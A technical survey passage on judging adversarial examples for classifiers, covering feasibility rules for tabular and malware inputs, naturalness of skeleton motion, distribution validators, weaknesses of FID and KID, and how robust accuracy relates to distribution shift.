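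The next check is whether the attack has changed any feature that a real attacker couldn't change, such as a blood group. A program can compare the altered record with the original, but someone who knows the setting has to list the fixed features. For example, a date of birth is fixed if a bank checks identity documents, but not if it accepts whatever the applicant types.

Programs can also test equations and inequalities between features. Simonetto and colleagues turn each rule into a penalty, which is |a − b| for the rule a = b and max(0, a − b) for the rule a ≤ b. A record is feasible if its penalties add up to zero. The edited loan has a penalty of |24 × 480 − 12,000| = 480. The test needs a small tolerance because banks round payments to the nearest cent. Researchers should first try the rules on genuine records, since a rule that many genuine records break is probably wrong.

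Correlations between fields are harder to judge. A high income is unusual for someone listed as unemployed, but the money could come from rent or investments. A model can estimate how typical a combination is, but people still have to decide how unusual a record can be before they reject it.

The last check, label preservation, is often the hardest for tabular data. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" in a loan application alters one feature and can leave a feasible record, but the applicant is now a greater risk, so a rejection may be correct. The correct label depends on whether the person would repay the loan, which a program cannot determine from the record alone and an expert can only estimate.

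### What researchers have checked

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviewed 53 studies that proposed attacks on tabular models. All 53 measured whether the attacks worked, and 44 considered feasibility in some form. Only 11 explicitly considered plausibility, and only six considered label preservation ("semantic preservation" in the review). Even studies that tried to preserve the label typically did not check whether they had succeeded.

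Many studies relied on distance. In 34, the attack used an Lp norm as an objective, and 12 reported Lp statistics for the finished examples without explaining what these meant for plausibility. One study used the distance to the nearest record in the training data. This measure would not catch the impossible loan either, because the loan lies very close to a genuine record. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for tabular attacks, measures imperceptibility partly by how many features change and how far the record moves. The impossible loan would score better than the 25-month version on both measures.

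Of the 53 studies that considered feasibility, only 13 dealt with all three kinds of constraint: ranges and types, fixed features, and relationships between features. Some relied on generative models to learn the relationships, but the review cites a finding that up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules. Of the 19 studies that enforced relationships explicitly, 14 wrote the rules by hand. A few extracted them from data, as *CaFA* (2025) does, which saves work but can turn a coincidence into a rule. If nobody in a sample borrowed more than 40,000, the extracted rules might wrongly exclude larger loans. The more recent *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of phishing and network-traffic classifiers, acknowledges that its attacks changed each feature independently and could break the dependencies between them.

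Some researchers reject the requirement to preserve the label. According to the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, Kireev and colleagues argue that an attack is a threat if it achieves the attacker's aim with a feasible record, even if the correct label changes. This makes sense for a lender that wants to know how easily people can manipulate its decisions. But if an applicant pays off a debt and becomes a safe borrower, approving the loan is not a model error. A study that counts such cases as attacks should report them separately.

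### How the rules change the results

Simonetto and colleagues compared attack success rates with and without the rules. Their loan data had 94 limits on feature values, 19 fixed features and 10 relationships between features. They tested PGD, which was designed for images, and their own attack, MoEvA2, which searches for records that fool the model, stay close to the original and obey the rules.

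| Data and model | Attack | Fools the model | Also obeys the rules |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Loans, neural network | PGD | 22.2% | 0% |
| Loans, neural network | MoEvA2 | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Botnet traffic, neural network | PGD | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet traffic, neural network | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% |
| Malware, random forest | MoEvA2 | 100% | 39.3% |

Every record that PGD used to fool the two neural networks was impossible, which left it with a final score of 0%. MoEvA2 fooled both networks almost every time with feasible records, so PGD's score does not show that they were safe. An evaluation therefore needs an attack that takes the rules into account during its search, as well as a filter that removes impossible records from the results.

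Simonetto and colleagues used a mathematical solver to repair PGD's botnet records. Every repaired record was feasible, but none still fooled the model. Researchers therefore need to test the model again after any repair, and to check that the same record is feasible and fools the model. In another botnet experiment, an attack found a feasible record for 79% of the originals and a record that fooled the model for 13%, but it never found a record that met both conditions.

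*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that gives unrealistic records less weight. In a test of the tool on a network-intrusion detector, using 1,000 records, one attack designed for images changed 81.8% of the detector's predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. Adding a step that corrected the records' format reduced the share of changed predictions to 42.9%.

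AURORA multiplies an attack's success rate by a weight, which is 1 up to a threshold distance from the original and then falls towards zero. The threshold was about 4, and the uncorrected attack had a typical distance of about 147. This gave it a weight of about 0.0014, which reduced its success rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. The corrected attack stayed within the threshold and kept its success rate of 42.9%. The 0.12% is a discounted score, not the share of records that were feasible and fooled the model.

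AURORA can miss impossible records that are close to their originals because the weight depends on distance. It penalises badly formatted categories only beyond the threshold, and it does not check equations between features. The loan with a payment of 480 would count as a full success.

Discounting bad records can also make a weak model look strong. AURORA combines its results into a robustness score from 0 to 100. In the worst case, the detector scored 73 against attacks that ignored the rules and 13 against attacks that followed them. Silva and colleagues warn that using only the first set could lead someone to wrongly conclude that the model was robust. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that rules greatly reduce the number of possible adversarial examples in network traffic, but keeping examples within valid ranges often makes them more damaging.

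### When the input is a program

A malware detector often works from a list of numbers that describes a program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the programs the problem space and the lists of numbers the feature space. A feature mapping φ converts a program z into its features, x = φ(z). An attack in the feature space finds a change δ that makes the detector misclassify x + δ, but a program with those features may not exist.

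An altered set of features may not match any real program. In the malware data that Simonetto and colleagues used, some features record whether a program imports particular functions, and another gives its total number of imports. If the features show twelve particular functions as imported but give a total of ten, no real program can match them. Even if a matching program exists, there is usually no formula for finding it from the features.

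Altering a real program can also change features the attacker did not intend to change, because added code may need other code to work. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, written η. The finished program has the features x + δ + η, and the detector may classify it correctly even if x + δ would have fooled the detector. Evaluators should therefore measure the success rate on finished programs.

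Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists, but the reverse does not hold. *Phantomware* (2026) adds that a detector may correctly identify every version of a malicious program that still behaves maliciously, in which case no attack can succeed, however well it searches.

For an attack in the problem space, Pierazzi and colleagues require researchers to specify four constraints:

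1. Available transformations: the changes the attacker can make. For example, an attacker might be able to add to a program but not remove anything.
2. Preserved semantics: the behaviour that must stay the same. The original z and the altered version z′ must give matching results on every test in a chosen set.
3. Plausibility: the properties that make z′ look genuine to a person who inspects it. Source code, for instance, may have to look as if a programmer wrote it.
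4. Robustness to preprocessing: the automatic processing that z′ must survive, such as image compression or the removal of unused code. Formally, A(z′) = z′ for every expected processing step A.

The formula for the fourth constraint is stricter than most evaluations need. Compressing a photograph usually changes some of its pixels, so even a genuine photograph could fail. A more useful test is whether the processed input still fools the model and meets the other criteria.

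No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave the same way, so researchers have to check behaviour with tests. Passing shows only that the programs matched under the conditions tested, and weak tests can be very misleading. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 altered Android apps from an earlier method. All 100 passed a basic installation check, but when the researchers ran 50 of them, only 32 matched the original's recorded behaviour (the paper's table gives 32, but its text gives 38). Unaltered programs should go through the same tests, because some may fail for reasons unrelated to the attack.

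A code change can preserve a program's behaviour and still look unnatural. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024), five professional developers judged each of a set of behaviour-preserving changes. They considered only 58.8% natural and disagreed noticeably about roughly a fifth.

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) combines several kinds of evidence. When statements are reordered, a program checks that none is missing and that each value is still set before it is used. The researchers also asked people whether the altered code looked natural and similar to the original. They could run the code from only one of their datasets, so the evidence about behaviour is weaker for the others.

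### Human movement

Some systems recognise actions such as walking or waving from the changing positions of a person's joints. An altered input to these systems is plausible if it obeys the rules of anatomy and physics. For example, bones keep the same length, and a foot that is supporting the body should not slide across the floor. As with loans and programs, an altered input can be close to the original and still break the rules of its domain.

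*Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues against metrics that only compare a movement with its original, for two reasons. Natural movements are a small part of all possible sequences of joint positions, so a sequence very close to a natural one may still be unnatural. People are also very sensitive to odd body movements, and can recognize them from experience of how bodies move, without seeing the original.

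Chang and colleagues propose a metric that needs no original:

naturalness = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (d⁴J/dt⁴) dt,

where J(t) is a joint's position at time t and T is the length of the movement. Lower scores are better. They justify the metric by the smooth way in which muscles activate, but it does not measure muscle activity. It uses the fourth derivative of position, which is large when acceleration changes unevenly, so it is really a measure of smoothness.

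Suppose a joint moves steadily by 1 cm per frame. The fourth derivative of its position is zero, and stays zero if an attack moves the whole sequence 10 cm to one side. If the attack instead moves the joint by 0.1 cm in a single frame, a standard approximation of the derivative gives 0.1, −0.4, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.1 around that frame. The metric can therefore detect a tiny jolt and ignore a much larger but harmless shift. But these five values add up to zero, so the formula as printed would miss the jolt. The reported scores presumably use absolute values, which add up to 1.6.

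Smoothness is an imperfect measure of naturalness, because a motionless skeleton would get a perfect score while a genuine stumble or punch might get a poor one. Scores therefore need to be compared with those of unaltered movements of the same kind, but the paper's results tables list only attacked movements.

On a collection of high-quality motion recordings, the new attack averaged 16.4 across four classifiers, compared with 111.3 for SMART, an earlier attack designed for skeleton data. On a much noisier collection, all five attacks scored between 396 and 413, probably because the noise hid most of the differences between them.

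Chang and colleagues also measured how much bones changed length and how much feet slid, and these measures sometimes gave a different ranking. Against one classifier, the new attack's movements were smoother than SMART's (16.3 against 29.3), but their feet slid more (0.079 against 0.047) and their bones changed length more (2.99 against 1.60), so a smooth movement can still be anatomically wrong.

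To check the results, Chang and colleagues showed volunteers mixed batches of original and attacked movements of the same type and asked which ones had probably been attacked. Volunteers picked out the new attack's movements least often. This supports the claim that the attack is harder to notice than the other attacks, although the paper does not give the number of participants. The finding is only indirect evidence for the metric, because the researchers did not test whether people were more suspicious of movements with worse scores. That test would require comparing the scores and human judgements of individual movements, including unaltered ones.

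## Testing whether inputs belong to the data distribution

Only a tiny fraction of all possible images could be real photographs. Setting every pixel at random, for example, will practically always produce static. Researchers therefore ask whether adversarial examples belong to the data distribution, meaning the kinds of input that occur in practice and how often each occurs.

Researchers can test whether a single input, such as an image, is typical of real data, or whether a whole set of inputs resembles a set of real ones. The results can differ. A set may resemble real data on average even if a few of its images are absurd, and a thousand copies of one real photograph would pass individually but fail as a set.

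### The data manifold

A 28-by-28 image of a digit has 784 pixels that can each change independently, but handwriting varies in far fewer ways, such as slant, thickness and the roundness of a loop. Many researchers assume that real images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface inside the space of all possible images. Thickening a pen stroke moves an image along this surface, while adding speckles to the background moves it off.

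Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched along the surface. They trained a GAN, whose generator G turns a latent vector z into an image, and a second network I, the inverter, which estimates the latent vector of an existing image. For an image x and a classifier f, their natural adversarial example is

x* = G(z*), where z* is the vector closest to I(x) for which f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

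The search samples thousands of vectors around I(x), widening the range until some of them change the prediction. It then keeps the one of these that is closest to I(x). In one case, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made a classifier label it a 3.

On photographs of churches and towers, the method sharpened a church's roof or turned a tree into a tower. These edits look natural, but people might also call the new picture a tower. The formula requires only a changed prediction, so staying on the manifold does not guarantee that the true label stays the same. The generator's copy of the original, G(I(x)), may also be inexact, and if the classifier mislabels that copy, the search succeeds before it has changed anything. A later attack, from *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks* (Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad, 2019), also limits the L2 distance from the original, which rules out the largest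 changes but brings back the problem of choosing a budget.

### Scoring one input by reconstruction

Nobody has a formula for the manifold of real photographs, so automated validators estimate it with an autoencoder, a type of neural network. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. Developers train the autoencoder on the same images as the classifier being tested. Because the list is short, the autoencoder relies on regularities in its training images and usually rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately. The validator rejects an image if the difference between it and its reconstruction exceeds a threshold.

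A low reconstruction error shows that an image is easy to rebuild, but an autoencoder can also easily rebuild some images that are not typical of its training data. Suppose all the training images are four-pixel patches of nearly uniform grey. A simple autoencoder could store each patch's average brightness and output it four times. It would rebuild (0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.50) as (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50), with a mean squared error of 0.0002. A threshold of 0.001 would reject a striped patch, (0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8), which has an error of 0.09. But it would accept a completely black patch, which has an error of zero, even if no training patch was close to black.

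Models that estimate an image's probability can also score unrealistic images higher than real ones. Take an image with 3,072 independent values, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable image has zeros everywhere, but the L2 norm of a random image is nearly always between 53 and 58, so random images almost never resemble it. A typicality test therefore rejects images with unusually high probability as well as unusually low. With real pictures, a model trained on CIFAR-10 can give house numbers a higher probability than CIFAR-10's own images, so Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) avoided it as a training set in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*.

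### Setting the threshold

Dola and colleagues' validator, which later papers call DAIV (distribution-aware input validation), calculates how probable the original image is from the mean and variance that the decoder outputs for each pixel. To set its threshold, DAIV uses an anomaly set, a collection of images that should fail. For handwritten digits, Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothing. DAIV tries a range of thresholds on both collections and keeps the one with the highest F-measure, a score that balances the two kinds of error. It misclassified under 2% of each collection.

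*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) presents SelfOracle, which warns a self-driving car when conditions have become unfamiliar. SelfOracle sets its threshold without examples of anomalies. It computes the reconstruction error of every normal training image, fits a Gamma distribution (a family of skewed curves) to these errors, and chooses the threshold that gives a desired false-alarm rate. For example, if the errors follow the simplest Gamma curve, the exponential, with an average of 0.0002, a 1% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at 0.0002 × ln(100) = 0.0009. Lowering the rate to 0.01% doubles the threshold to 0.0018. In a driving simulator with added rain, snow and darkness, SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

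Each method leaves some errors uncontrolled. SelfOracle's false-alarm rate doesn't determine how many bad images it accepts. DAIV's threshold separates digits from clothing, but a damaged digit may resemble neither.

The results also depend on the choice of generative model. Dola and colleagues judged an average of 42% of the images from three test generators to be invalid. Depending on the classifier under test, their autoencoder rejected from under 1% to 46% of the digits from one of these generators, DLFuzz, which adds faint noise. When they replaced the autoencoder with another model, PixelCNN++, it rejected all of the DLFuzz digits.

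### Comparing validators with people

Riccio and Tonella tested both validators against human judgement. They ran five test generators:

- DeepXplore changes the lighting or covers parts of an image, and DLFuzz adds noise.
- Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal values of a generative model.
- DeepJanus converts a digit to an outline, bends the outline and redraws it.

Each generator produced 100 misclassified images from MNIST and 100 from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, always starting from an image of a 5. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 ImageNet images, starting from images of pizzas. SelfOracle's false-alarm rate was 0.01%. The researchers recruited 220 assessors online, and two of them judged each image. The table's last two columns cover only images on which both assessors agreed, and the final column gives the share of recognisable images that kept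 their label.

| Dataset | Generator | DAIV accepted | SelfOracle accepted | People recognised | Label kept |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
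| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

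Averaged over the datasets, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella describe this as a good match, but people recognised most of the images, so a validator could agree with them often by accepting everything. The two assessors agreed on 914 images and found 819 of them recognisable, so accepting everything would have been right 90% of the time. SelfOracle was right on 741 (81%) and DAIV on 643 (70%).

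Of the 95 images that people could not recognise, SelfOracle rejected 29. All 29 were DeepJanus house numbers, and it rejected nearly every image in that group, whether or not people could recognise it. DAIV rejected 40 of the 95, along with 216 images that people recognised.

Many of the wrongly rejected images were digits with slightly altered backgrounds. Every MNIST training image has a black background, so faint noise that people ignore puts a digit outside the distribution the autoencoder learned. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people agreed were recognisable, which suggests that many of the images counted in Dola and colleagues' 42% were also valid. DeepJanus's house numbers were rejected because they were black and white, unlike the colour photographs in the training set.

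On ImageNet, the validators made the opposite mistake and accepted everything. They accepted even Sinvad's incoherent patchworks, because an autoencoder trained on so many varied photographs learns edges and textures from which it can rebuild almost anything. DAIV's anomaly set consisted of photographs of celebrities, which helped little because faces contain many of the same features. Both validators also accepted all 18 of the DeepXplore digits that people found unrecognisable. Some of DeepXplore's images were almost entirely black or white, and a black image may be easy to rebuild for the same reason as the black patch in the toy example.

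Sinvad's house-number images show why a domain check cannot replace a label check. Both validators accepted all 100 images, and people recognised 90% of the images on which they agreed. But only about six of the 67 recognisable images (9%) still showed the original digit. In most of the others, the classifier may have correctly read a new digit and been marked wrong. The later benchmark of generative models found similar losses of the original label.

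### Newer validators and generators

Riccio and Tonella suggest training validators on slightly noisy images and adding information from people. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) takes the second approach, combining several image metrics with active learning, in which people label the images the program selects as most informative. The resulting validator significantly outperforms one that uses only an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

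Another option is to check directly whether the image contains the expected object. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (November 2026) uses an automatic detector for this and compares its results with the judgments of seven people on 699 generated images. The detector and the people agreed on 521 images (75%). The detector rejected 99 images in which people saw the object and passed 79 in which they did not. The detector comes closer to testing label preservation than an autoencoder does, but it makes too many mistakes in both directions to replace human checks.

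Generators can also be adjusted to produce fewer bad images. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) pulls each latent vector towards the average, where a generator tends to make its most conventional images. In a small test on MNIST, two assessors accepted 44% of the images made without this step (11 of 25) and 80% of those made with a moderate pull. The pull probably also makes the images less varied.

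Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) argue in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* that older GANs and autoencoders could not represent complex images well enough. The researchers adjust a diffusion model separately for each test image until the classifier fails. People rated the resulting images up to 90% more realistic than those from earlier methods.

### Comparing whole sets with FID

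The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. A network called Inception, trained on ImageNet, converts each image into 2,048 features. FID summarises each set by its average features μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For real images R and generated or altered images G,

FID = ‖μ_R − μ_G‖² + Tr(Σ_R + Σ_G − 2(Σ_R Σ_G)^½),

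where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this reduces to

FID = (μ_R − μ_G)² + (σ_R − σ_G)²,

the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If real images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and altered images have 11 and 2.5, the FID is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. Lower is better.

FID is computed from averages over all the images, so it can hide a few terrible ones. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real images. One attack leaves 990 of 1,000 images looking like real ones but turns the other ten into nonsense with a value of 5, which almost no real image would have. The mean rises to 0.05 and the standard deviation to 1.112, so the FID is 0.05² + 0.112² = 0.015. A second attack makes every image very slightly brighter, which raises the feature by 0.2 and gives an FID of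 0.04, a worse (higher) score than that of the attack that ruined ten images.

FID can even be zero for sets that have nothing in common. If half the images in a set have a value of −1 and half have 1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, as in the real set. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that almost any distribution has a counterpart like this. Chen also used a program to adjust 512 images of noise until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, lower than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs that were not in the reference set.

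### Attacks on FID

FID relies on a neural network, so adversarial perturbations can change it directly. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) altered each ImageNet photograph to move its Inception features as far as possible from their original values, changing no pixel by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The photographs looked the same, but the FID between the original and altered sets rose from 0 to 7,929. They also made images of random-looking noise whose features matched those of real photographs, and these had an FID of 1.05.

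A perturbation designed to fool one image classifier may also disturb Inception's features, so a high FID may partly measure how well the attack transfers to Inception. Alfarra and colleagues replaced Inception with a version trained to resist perturbations, and the same perturbation budget of 0.01 then raised FID to only 4.5 or 21.0, depending on the strength of the training.

Developers who optimise for FID can also improve the score without improving the images. In *AdvFD* (2026), adding the same visible noise pattern to all of a generator's images improved their FID from 3.31 to 2.56. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) used FID as a training objective and reached an FID of 0.72. When features from newer networks were used for training instead, the images looked better but had a worse FID, so a ranking of generators can depend on which network supplies the features.

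Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, found that the link between FID and image quality depends on the set of real images used for comparison. This was still true when they used features from DINOv2, a newer network, or replaced the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance.

### Sample size

Two random samples of real images never have exactly the same mean and covariance. FID squares these differences, so they add up across the 2,048 features instead of cancelling out. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compared CIFAR-10's training and test images, which come from the same source and should score close to zero, but the FID was about 8.1 even with 10,000 images.

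Using the same number of images for every attack helps, but the size of the bias also depends on the generator, so it can still reverse a ranking. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows this and gives a way to estimate the score for infinitely many images. In the simplest version of the method, a researcher computes FID on one-third of the images and on two-thirds, doubles the second score and subtracts the first. If 1,000 images score 11 and 2,000 score 8, the estimate is 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. This removes the part of the bias that halves when the sample doubles.

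*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary FID needs a number of images proportional to the square of the number of features. Its more elaborate extrapolation was about as accurate with 10,000 images as the earlier method was with 50,000. Adversarial sets are often far smaller. If a set has only a few hundred examples, researchers can at least compute FID for equally large random samples of unaltered images, to show how high it would be without any attack.

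### Kernel distance

The kernel inception distance (KID) uses the same features but compares images in pairs. A formula called a kernel, k(a, b) = (a·b/d + 1)³, gives the similarity of two images with d features each. KID is then

average similarity within the real set + average similarity within the altered set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

If these averages are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, KID is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1.4 = 0.3. Lower is better. The standard estimator leaves out each image's similarity to itself, so KID is not systematically too high for small samples, though it can still vary a lot between samples. *M3-Score* (2026), a study of generated medical images, describes KID as far more reliable than FID for small sets. The study also covers CMMD, a kernel distance that uses features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions.

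Chen points out that KID also misses some differences, because this kernel cannot distinguish two distributions with the same means, variances and third-order statistics. Chen's alternative, ZID, combines six statistics in a permutation test. The test shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times and checks how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the actual ones. None of 499 shuffles produced a difference as large as the one between the noise images and real photographs. With enough images, however, such a test will also detect harmless differences, so a significant result doesn't mean that the adversarial examples look wrong.

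### Precision and recall

A single distance mixes up quality and variety, but precision and recall measure them separately. Each image is given a neighbourhood that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision is the share of altered images that fall inside at least one real image's neighbourhood, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one altered image's neighbourhood. Precision matters more for judging adversarial examples, because low recall does not make any individual image less convincing. For example, an attack that produces convincing pictures of only dogs would have high precision and low recall against all of ImageNet.

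One unusual real image can inflate precision. Suppose four real images have feature values of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and k is 1. The first three neighbourhoods extend by 1 in each direction, but the last extends by 7 and covers everything from 3 to 17. An altered image at 5 counts as realistic even though no real image is close to it. Density reduces this problem by counting how many real neighbourhoods contain each altered image, so an image at 2.5 counts twice and the one at 5 counts only once. Coverage, a companion to recall, is the share of real neighbourhoods that contain at least one altered image.

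*Position* (2025) ran simple sanity checks on metrics of quality and variety, and every metric failed many of them. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports FID as one of nine quality measures for adversarial images, but notes that it is sensitive to preprocessing and sample size on small adversarial sets. The real and adversarial images therefore need to go through the same preprocessing, including any resizing and compression. The real set should also contain the originals of the altered images or others from the same classes. Otherwise, an attack that succeeds mainly on dogs will get a poor FID simply because its images include a higher proportion of dogs than the real set.

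## Using robustness and distribution-shift measures together

An attack success rate measures how often a model gets altered inputs wrong, while measures such as FID compare those inputs with real ones. Neither result can be worked out from the other, so looking at both helps to explain a failure. A model may misread an altered photograph because it is too sensitive to tiny changes, or because the photograph is unlike its training images. Fixing one of these weaknesses may not help with the other.

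### Three quantities

Let D be the distribution of ordinary inputs x with correct labels y, and let f be a classifier. Robust accuracy is the probability that f stays right whatever an attacker does within the budget ε:

RA(ε) = Pr[f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Robustness measures how stable the model is in the worst case near each test input, but not whether the perturbed inputs will ever occur.

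Accuracy under shift is ordinary accuracy on a changed distribution D′, such as photographs taken in fog:

A(D′) = Pr[f(x) = y], with (x, y) drawn from D′.

This is an average, so a few inputs that cause terrible mistakes barely affect it if they are rare.

The size of the shift is a distance between D and D′, and does not involve f at all. FID is one such distance. Another is the Wasserstein distance, which pairs inputs from D with inputs from D′ and finds the pairing with the least average movement:

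W(D, D′) = the smallest possible average of ‖x′ − x‖.

If D and D′ were two heaps of sand, W would be the smallest average distance the grains must travel to turn one into the other. In this section, two inputs can be paired only if they have the same label.

Worst cases and averages can differ greatly for images. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of adversarial robustness, notes that random noise usually has to be very strong to fool a neural network, although a tiny adversarial perturbation is enough. A linear classifier shows why. On a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, a perturbation in a random direction typically moves the classifier's score only 1/√3,072, or about 1/55, as far as the worst perturbation of the same L2 norm.

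### A worked example

Suppose each input is a single number. Inputs from class A follow a bell curve centred at −2, inputs from class B follow one centred at +2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The classes are equally common. The classifier labels negative numbers "A" and positive numbers "B".

The classifier's clean accuracy is Φ(2) = 97.7%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. An attacker who can move each point by 0.5 moves class A to the right and class B to the left. Both centres are then 1.5 from the boundary, so the robust accuracy for a budget of 0.5 is Φ(1.5) = 93.3%.

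Now suppose a badly calibrated sensor adds 0.5 to every reading. This moves class A closer to the boundary and class B further away, so accuracy is the average of Φ(1.5) and Φ(2.5), or 96.3%. If the sensor adds 1.5, accuracy is the average of Φ(0.5) and Φ(3.5), or 84.6%.

| Change | Size of shift (W) | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 97.7% |
| Every point 0.5 towards the other class | 0.5 | 93.3% |
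| Every point 0.5 to the right | 0.5 | 96.3% |
| Every point 0.5 away from the other class | 0.5 | 99.4% |
| Every point 1.5 to the right | 1.5 | 84.6% |

Three of these changes are the same size, but one of them makes the classifier more accurate. The harm a shift does therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

### What robust accuracy guarantees

Robust accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy after any change that preserves the labels and moves no input further than ε, because an input counts towards robust accuracy only if it stays correctly classified wherever it moves within that distance. In the example, no label-preserving change of up to 0.5 per point can reduce accuracy below 93.3%, and accuracy under the sensor error of 0.5 is 96.3%.

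The sensor error of 1.5 lowers accuracy to 84.6%, which does not contradict the bound because the error exceeds the budget. Robust accuracy for a budget of 1.5 is Φ(0.5) = 69.1%, which is a valid but loose lower bound on accuracy under this shift.

Two models with nearly the same robust accuracy can behave very differently under shifts larger than the perturbation budget. For example, a second classifier that answers "B" only between 0 and 5, and "A" everywhere else, has a robust accuracy of 93.0% at a budget of 0.5, almost the same as the original's 93.3%. If class B moves 3 to the right while class A doesn't move, the original classifier's accuracy is 98.9%, but the second one's is 73.9% because half of class B is now above 5.

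The bound can also fail in practice, because researchers usually estimate robust accuracy by running attacks, and an attack can miss perturbations that would have worked. The measured figure may therefore be too high to be a true lower bound. Only a mathematical proof about the model can guarantee the bound.

### The worst distribution within a given distance

Distributionally robust methods combine the worst case with the idea of a shift. They consider every distribution within some distance ρ of the original, and look for the one on which the model does worst:

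worst-case accuracy = the minimum of A(D′) over all D′ with W(D, D′) ≤ ρ.

Developers can also train a model this way, by minimising its loss on the worst distribution instead of on the original one.

A limit on Wasserstein distance restricts only how far inputs move on average. An attacker can therefore leave alone any input that is already misclassified or would need a large change, and use the budget on other inputs. If the limit applied to each input separately, attacking every input within its budget would produce the worst distribution, and the minimum accuracy would equal robust accuracy.

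In the example, an attacker whose average movement is limited does best by starting with the points closest to the boundary and moving each one just far enough to cross it. With an average movement of 0.5, the attacker can flip every point up to 1.86 from the boundary, which reduces accuracy to 55.7%. Accuracy was 93.3% when each point could move at most 0.5. An attacker can get the same 93.3% with an average movement of just 0.013 by moving only the points within 0.5 of the boundary. An "epsilon of 0.5" is therefore ambiguous unless a paper states whether it limits each input or the average.

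The Wasserstein distance suits this purpose better than some other measures of shift. Suppose an attack adds the same faint watermark to every image, and no original image has one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure based on ratios of probabilities, is infinite however faint the watermark is, whereas the Wasserstein distance shrinks as the watermark fades.

### Guaranteed accuracy under shift

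Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, guarantee a minimum accuracy for every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance. Their method adds random noise to each input before the model classifies it. For noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that a shift of size ρ can change the model's accuracy by at most

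ψ(ρ) = erf(ρ / (2√2 σ)),

where erf, the error function, rises from 0 to 1 as the shift grows.

Adding random noise to two nearby inputs makes them hard to tell apart because their noisy versions overlap, so the model's chance of being right must be similar for both. The two chances differ by at most ψ of the distance between the inputs. Averaging over all the pairs of original and shifted inputs extends this bound to the whole distribution. Because ψ rises ever more slowly, its average over the pairs can't exceed ψ of the average distance.

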